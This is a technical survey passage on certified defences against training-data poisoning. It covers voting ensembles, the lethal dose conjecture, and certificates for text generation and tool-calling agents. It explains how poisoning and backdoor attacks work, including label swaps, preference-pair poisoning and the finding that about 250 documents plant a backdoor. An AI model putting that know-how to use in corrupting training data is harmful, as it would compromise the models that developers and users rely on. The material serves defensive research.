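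According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting defences also cover backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. The relevant votes are then those for the input with the trigger.

### Certified counts for images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified prediction.

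| Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the training set into more parts gives more votes, but each model is then trained on fewer images. The extra votes outweigh the lost accuracy for digits, even though a single model is right only half the time, but not for CIFAR-10. The defence tolerates nine changes on CIFAR-10, or 0.018% of the training set, and its accuracy is far below the roughly 95% that an ordinary network reaches on the same images.

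The vote tolerates many more corrupted examples if the adversary can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs its own part of the data only to learn which label belongs to which kind of image. With 1,000 parts, the vote reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

In the table, the adversary can choose a different attack for each test image. An adversary who must use one corrupted dataset for all the images does less damage. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, calculated the difference for a single change to CIFAR-10 with 50 parts. Accuracy was guaranteed to be at least 67.9% if the change could differ from image to image, and at least 68.8% if the same change applied to all of them.

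The same paper improves the certificates by letting the parts overlap. In one version, the method cuts CIFAR-10 into 1,600 small pieces and trains 1,600 models on 32 pieces each. Each model still trains on about 1,000 images, and each image still reaches 2% of the models. But some of the 32 models that share a corrupted piece already vote for labels other than the winner. Suppose 20 vote for the winner, 4 for the runner-up and 8 for other labels. If all 32 switch to the runner-up, the lead falls by 20 × 2 + 8 = 48 votes. The original method has to assume a fall equivalent to 64 votes, because the adversary can always pick a part whose only model votes for the winner.

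The share of CIFAR-10 images whose predictions were correct and certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. The improvement requires 32 times as many models.

### Voting on text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A certificate for one token assumes that the earlier tokens are unchanged, so it no longer applies if an adversary changes one of them. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, solve this by having the models vote on every token before any of them continues. A passage then tolerates as many changes to the training data as its least robust token does.

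They also separate two guarantees. Stability means that the text does not change at all, and validity means that the adversary cannot produce a particular harmful text. Suppose 45 of 100 models vote for "You", 45 for "To" and 10 for the first word of a harmful instruction. Changing a single vote can decide between the two harmless words, so stability tolerates almost no changes. To make the harmful word win, however, the adversary has to take votes from both leaders. This requires at least 24 changes, which bring the count to 33, 33 and 34.

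Their largest test used an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2, a model with a billion weights, on each part. For the median request, changing the choice to another valid tool call would take at least 249 corrupted examples, or 0.5% of the data. The maximum with 500 parts is about 250, so the models were almost unanimous for at least half the requests. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, but running the models in parallel removes the delay.

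All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, which helps explain how they can agree after only 100 examples each. Sharing that model also means the guarantee covers only corruption in the fine-tuning data. If an attacker planted a backdoor during pretraining, every copy could inherit it, and all 500 would then vote for the attacker's choice.

Preference data gave weaker results. With 20 parts, the basic vote certified about six tokens of text against one corrupted example and less than one token against nine. In practice, the vote did better than its certificate guaranteed. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack worked in 48.9% of cases on a single OLMo model and in 5.7% on the vote. The certificate doesn't guarantee this protection, since nearly every part must have contained poisoned pairs. One likely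 reason for the protection is that a word that each model chooses only some of the time rarely wins a vote among 20 models. Each model also saw only a twentieth of the poisoned pairs.

### The lethal dose conjecture

A voting defence can split its training set into more parts if each model needs less data. If a model needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N examples can train N/n such models, and the vote tolerates a number of changes proportional to N/n. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjectured that no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

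Formally, n is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict a given input's most likely label with a fixed probability, say 90%. The conjecture is that for every learner and every training set size N, an adversary can reduce that probability to the level of random guessing by changing, on average, at most a constant times N/n examples. The limit applies to each input separately, so it may be lower for a confusing handwritten 8 than for a clear 1.

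The conjecture excludes learners that ignore the data, since a rule that always outputs "cat" labels a picture of a cat correctly however many training examples are corrupted. Wang and colleagues exclude them with a symmetry condition suited to each task. Statisticians used equivariance to rule out constant estimators for the same reason.

The simplest proof concerns a task with q inputs and q labels (say, q = 1,000), in which each input has its own label and the learner must learn the pairing. Each training example shows a random input with its correct label. The symmetry condition is that swapping two labels throughout the training data also swaps them in the learner's predictions.

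The learner knows the input's label if the input appears in the training data. If the input is absent and at least one other label is also missing, the learner cannot tell the missing labels apart and is right at most half the time. Reaching 90% accuracy therefore takes at least about 800 examples. With about 2,300 examples, the input has a 90% probability of having appeared. So n is proportional to q.

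For the attack, suppose the learner gives the correct label y₀ with a probability above 1/1,000. The probabilities of all labels sum to 1, so some other label y₁ has a probability of at most 1/1,000. The adversary swaps y₀ and y₁ wherever they occur. The learner now gives y₀ with the probability it used to give y₁, which is no better than guessing. The two labels make up 2/q of the data, so the adversary changes about 2,000 examples in a million. The altered dataset is a clean dataset for a different pairing, so no defence can detect the change. The shift argument for the median works the same way.

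Wang and colleagues also prove the case of pure memorisation, where m inputs have unrelated labels. Learning the label of one input takes a number of examples proportional to m. If an adversary deletes every example of that input, N/m on average, the learner can only guess its label.

### The argument from total variation distance

The more general argument concerns two possible worlds, in which clean examples come from the distributions U and V and the input has different correct labels. A learner that is right in both worlds must be able to tell U from V. Their total variation distance δ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is possible to draw examples from U and V in pairs so that the two members of a pair differ only with probability δ. This has two consequences:

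- In n pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most nδ. Telling the worlds apart with a fixed reliability therefore takes at least a constant times 1/δ clean examples.
- An adversary can turn a dataset from U into one from V by replacing each example with its partner. This changes δN examples on average, and afterwards no learner can tell which world it is in.

The results fit the conjecture if about 1/δ examples are also enough to tell the worlds apart. This is true when the worlds differ in a rare but unmistakable event. If one document in a million states a fact, a few million documents will reveal it, and an adversary has to corrupt about one document in a million to hide it.

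The conjecture is too pessimistic when labels are noisy. Suppose that 51% of the labels for an input are positive in one world and 49% in the other. Then δ is 2% and 1/δ is 50, but a majority count needs about 4,100 labels (n) to be right 90% of the time. With a million labels (N), N/n is about 240, yet reversing a majority of 510,000 to 490,000 takes about 10,000 changed labels, which is about 40 times as many. With a majority of 50.1%, the factor is about 400, so multiplying N/n by a constant cannot correct the formula. The conjecture as stated covers such cases because it defines the correct answer as the most likely label.

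The same gap affects the last proof, which covers classes that follow normal distributions. Wang and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to learn is at least proportional to q/Δ, where q is the number of classes and Δ is small when the input is almost equally close to two class centres. They also give an attack that changes a share of the data proportional to Δ/q. But when Δ is small, learning takes about q/Δ² examples even with a single measured variable, so n is much larger than the lower bound, and the attack changes many more than N/n examples.

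| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| A vote tolerates changes up to half its lead | Proved for any deterministic training method |
| The limit is proportional to N/n for the pairing and memorisation tasks | Proved |
| The limit is proportional to N/n for normally distributed classes | Supported by bounds that match only if the classes are clearly separated |
| The limit is proportional to N/n for every task | Conjectured, and wrong for very noisy labels |

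Where the conjecture holds, voting is the best possible defence up to a constant factor, and improving it means finding models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as many original images for the same accuracy, so the vote could use twice as many parts and tolerated about twice as many changes. For traffic signs, the number of changes tolerated more than tripled.

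### Attacks on a single input

Learning theorists reached similar limits by studying an adversary who knows which input the model will face and corrupts the training data to spoil that one prediction. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, proved that if the number of corrupted examples, m, grows more slowly than the dataset size, N, every learnable class of rules stays learnable, with certificates. The proof uses a vote among about √(mN) models, each trained on √(N/m) examples. If m stays fixed, adding clean data makes each model more accurate and reduces the share of models the adversary can reach. With 100 corrupted examples in a million, there are 10,000 models with 100 examples each, and the adversary can reach 1% of them. With 100 in a hundred million, there are 100,000 models with 1,000 examples each, and the adversary can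 reach only 0.1%.

When the corrupted share stays constant, however, an adversary may be able to ruin almost any prediction it chooses, and in an example from Gao and colleagues it needs to corrupt only 1% of the data. Positive points lie on a circle above the origin and negative points on a matching circle below it, and the learner has to find a plane through the origin that separates them. To spoil the prediction for one point, the adversary flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane separates the altered data perfectly, so the learner is likely to choose it. A model trained on any one corrupted dataset misclassifies only the points on the two altered arcs, so the average error stays near 1%, in line with the limit for malicious noise.

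Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, nevertheless found a learner that keeps the error under such attacks to at most a constant times

d · ε

where ε is the corrupted share and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For planes through the origin in three dimensions, d is 3. They assume that some rule in the class is always right on clean data. They also prove that for nearly every class there is a distribution of inputs on which no learner can do better, apart from the constant.

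The two results are consistent because the theorem of Gao and colleagues covers only learners whose error on clean data shrinks to zero as the data grow. With enough data, such a learner picks up a pattern that appears in 1% of the examples, even if the pattern is false. The error of Hanneke and colleagues' learner does not shrink to zero. At ε = 0.1%, it splits a million examples into 7,000 parts of about 143 examples each, and the adversary can corrupt at most 1,000 of those parts. More data add parts without making them larger, so the individual models never become accurate enough to pick up the false pattern.

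Their formula also agrees with N/n. In the hardest cases, reaching an error of e on clean data takes about d/e examples, so N/n is about eN/d. Setting d · ε equal to e gives the same number of corrupted examples. This agreement confirms the scaling for the worst distribution of inputs, averaged over inputs, but not for every task and every input.

Attacks can do more damage when even the best rule makes mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for any deterministic learner there is a problem in which an attack raises the learner's error to at least twice the best rule's, apart from a term that vanishes with more data. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of inputs, the learner is wrong on at least about 10%. The attack needs only about √N corrupted examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

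### Why the count stayed constant in language models

The conjecture implies that the best possible defence tolerates a number of corrupted examples, N/n, that grows with the data. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tested, because they used ordinary training without such a defence.

In this case, a vote would again make the number of corrupted documents tolerated grow with the amount of training text. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, enough to train 21 models of the smallest size on 12 billion tokens each. A clean model of that size writes normal text after an unfamiliar string, so ordinary documents are enough to teach it the correct behaviour. The proof would certify the vote against at most ten corrupted documents, because it assumes that one document can take over a model. Souly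 and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to take over a model. If that also holds here, an attacker would need more than 1,100 documents to control 11 of the 21 models, and twice as much text would double that number. But users would get the output of 21 small models instead of one with 13 billion weights.

The ratio N/n grows only if the additional data bear on the attacked input. Suppose 40 web pages state an obscure fact that nobody could infer from anything else. If the dataset size N grows tenfold but still only those 40 pages state the fact, the sample size n must also grow tenfold for a random sample to include one of them. N/n is then unchanged, and an adversary still has to outweigh or remove only about 40 pages. For facts of this kind, no defence can tolerate more than a fixed number of corrupted examples, however large the dataset.

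### Does robust statistics make large models impossible to secure?

El-Mhamdi and co-authors argued in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) that models cannot be both arbitrarily accurate and secure. They argued that high accuracy seems to require memorising large datasets. Much of that data comes from users, who differ greatly from one another and some of whom are fake. The paper also surveys statistical lower bounds, which it presents as a strong case against the possibility of accurate large models with strong security guarantees.

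The premise about fake users is hard to dispute for text from the open web. Allouah and colleagues' theorem about honest machines with different data firmly supports the premise about differences between users. However, for a small corrupted share, the minimum error in that theorem is proportional to the share, so it shrinks towards zero if the number of fake documents stays fixed while the dataset grows. The theorem also concerns the average loss for a strongly convex problem, so it cannot explain why a backdoor works.

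The number of weights matters less than the earliest results suggested, because filtering can keep the error from growing as weights are added. Filtering needs an impractical number of gradients for a large model, but this is an obstacle for the known methods with proofs and does not show that every defence must fail. Voting avoids the problem because it does not involve robust gradient estimation.

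The premise of memorisation carries over best, because the proof for unrelated labels applies to any fact that a model can only learn by heart. For such a fact, any defence can tolerate at most about as many corrupted examples as there are honest sources. Voting lowers the limit further. If the fact appears on 40 pages and the training data is split into 500 parts, at least 460 of the models never see it, and the vote will probably get it wrong even without an attack.

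The argument therefore holds for rarely documented facts, and a model that has to be right about all of them cannot be secure against fake documents. It does not apply to behaviour that a model can learn from many independent examples, as the certificates for tool calls show. The lower bounds also assume that the training data are the only evidence about which sources are honest, but a developer may be able to check who wrote a page or compare it with a trusted reference work.
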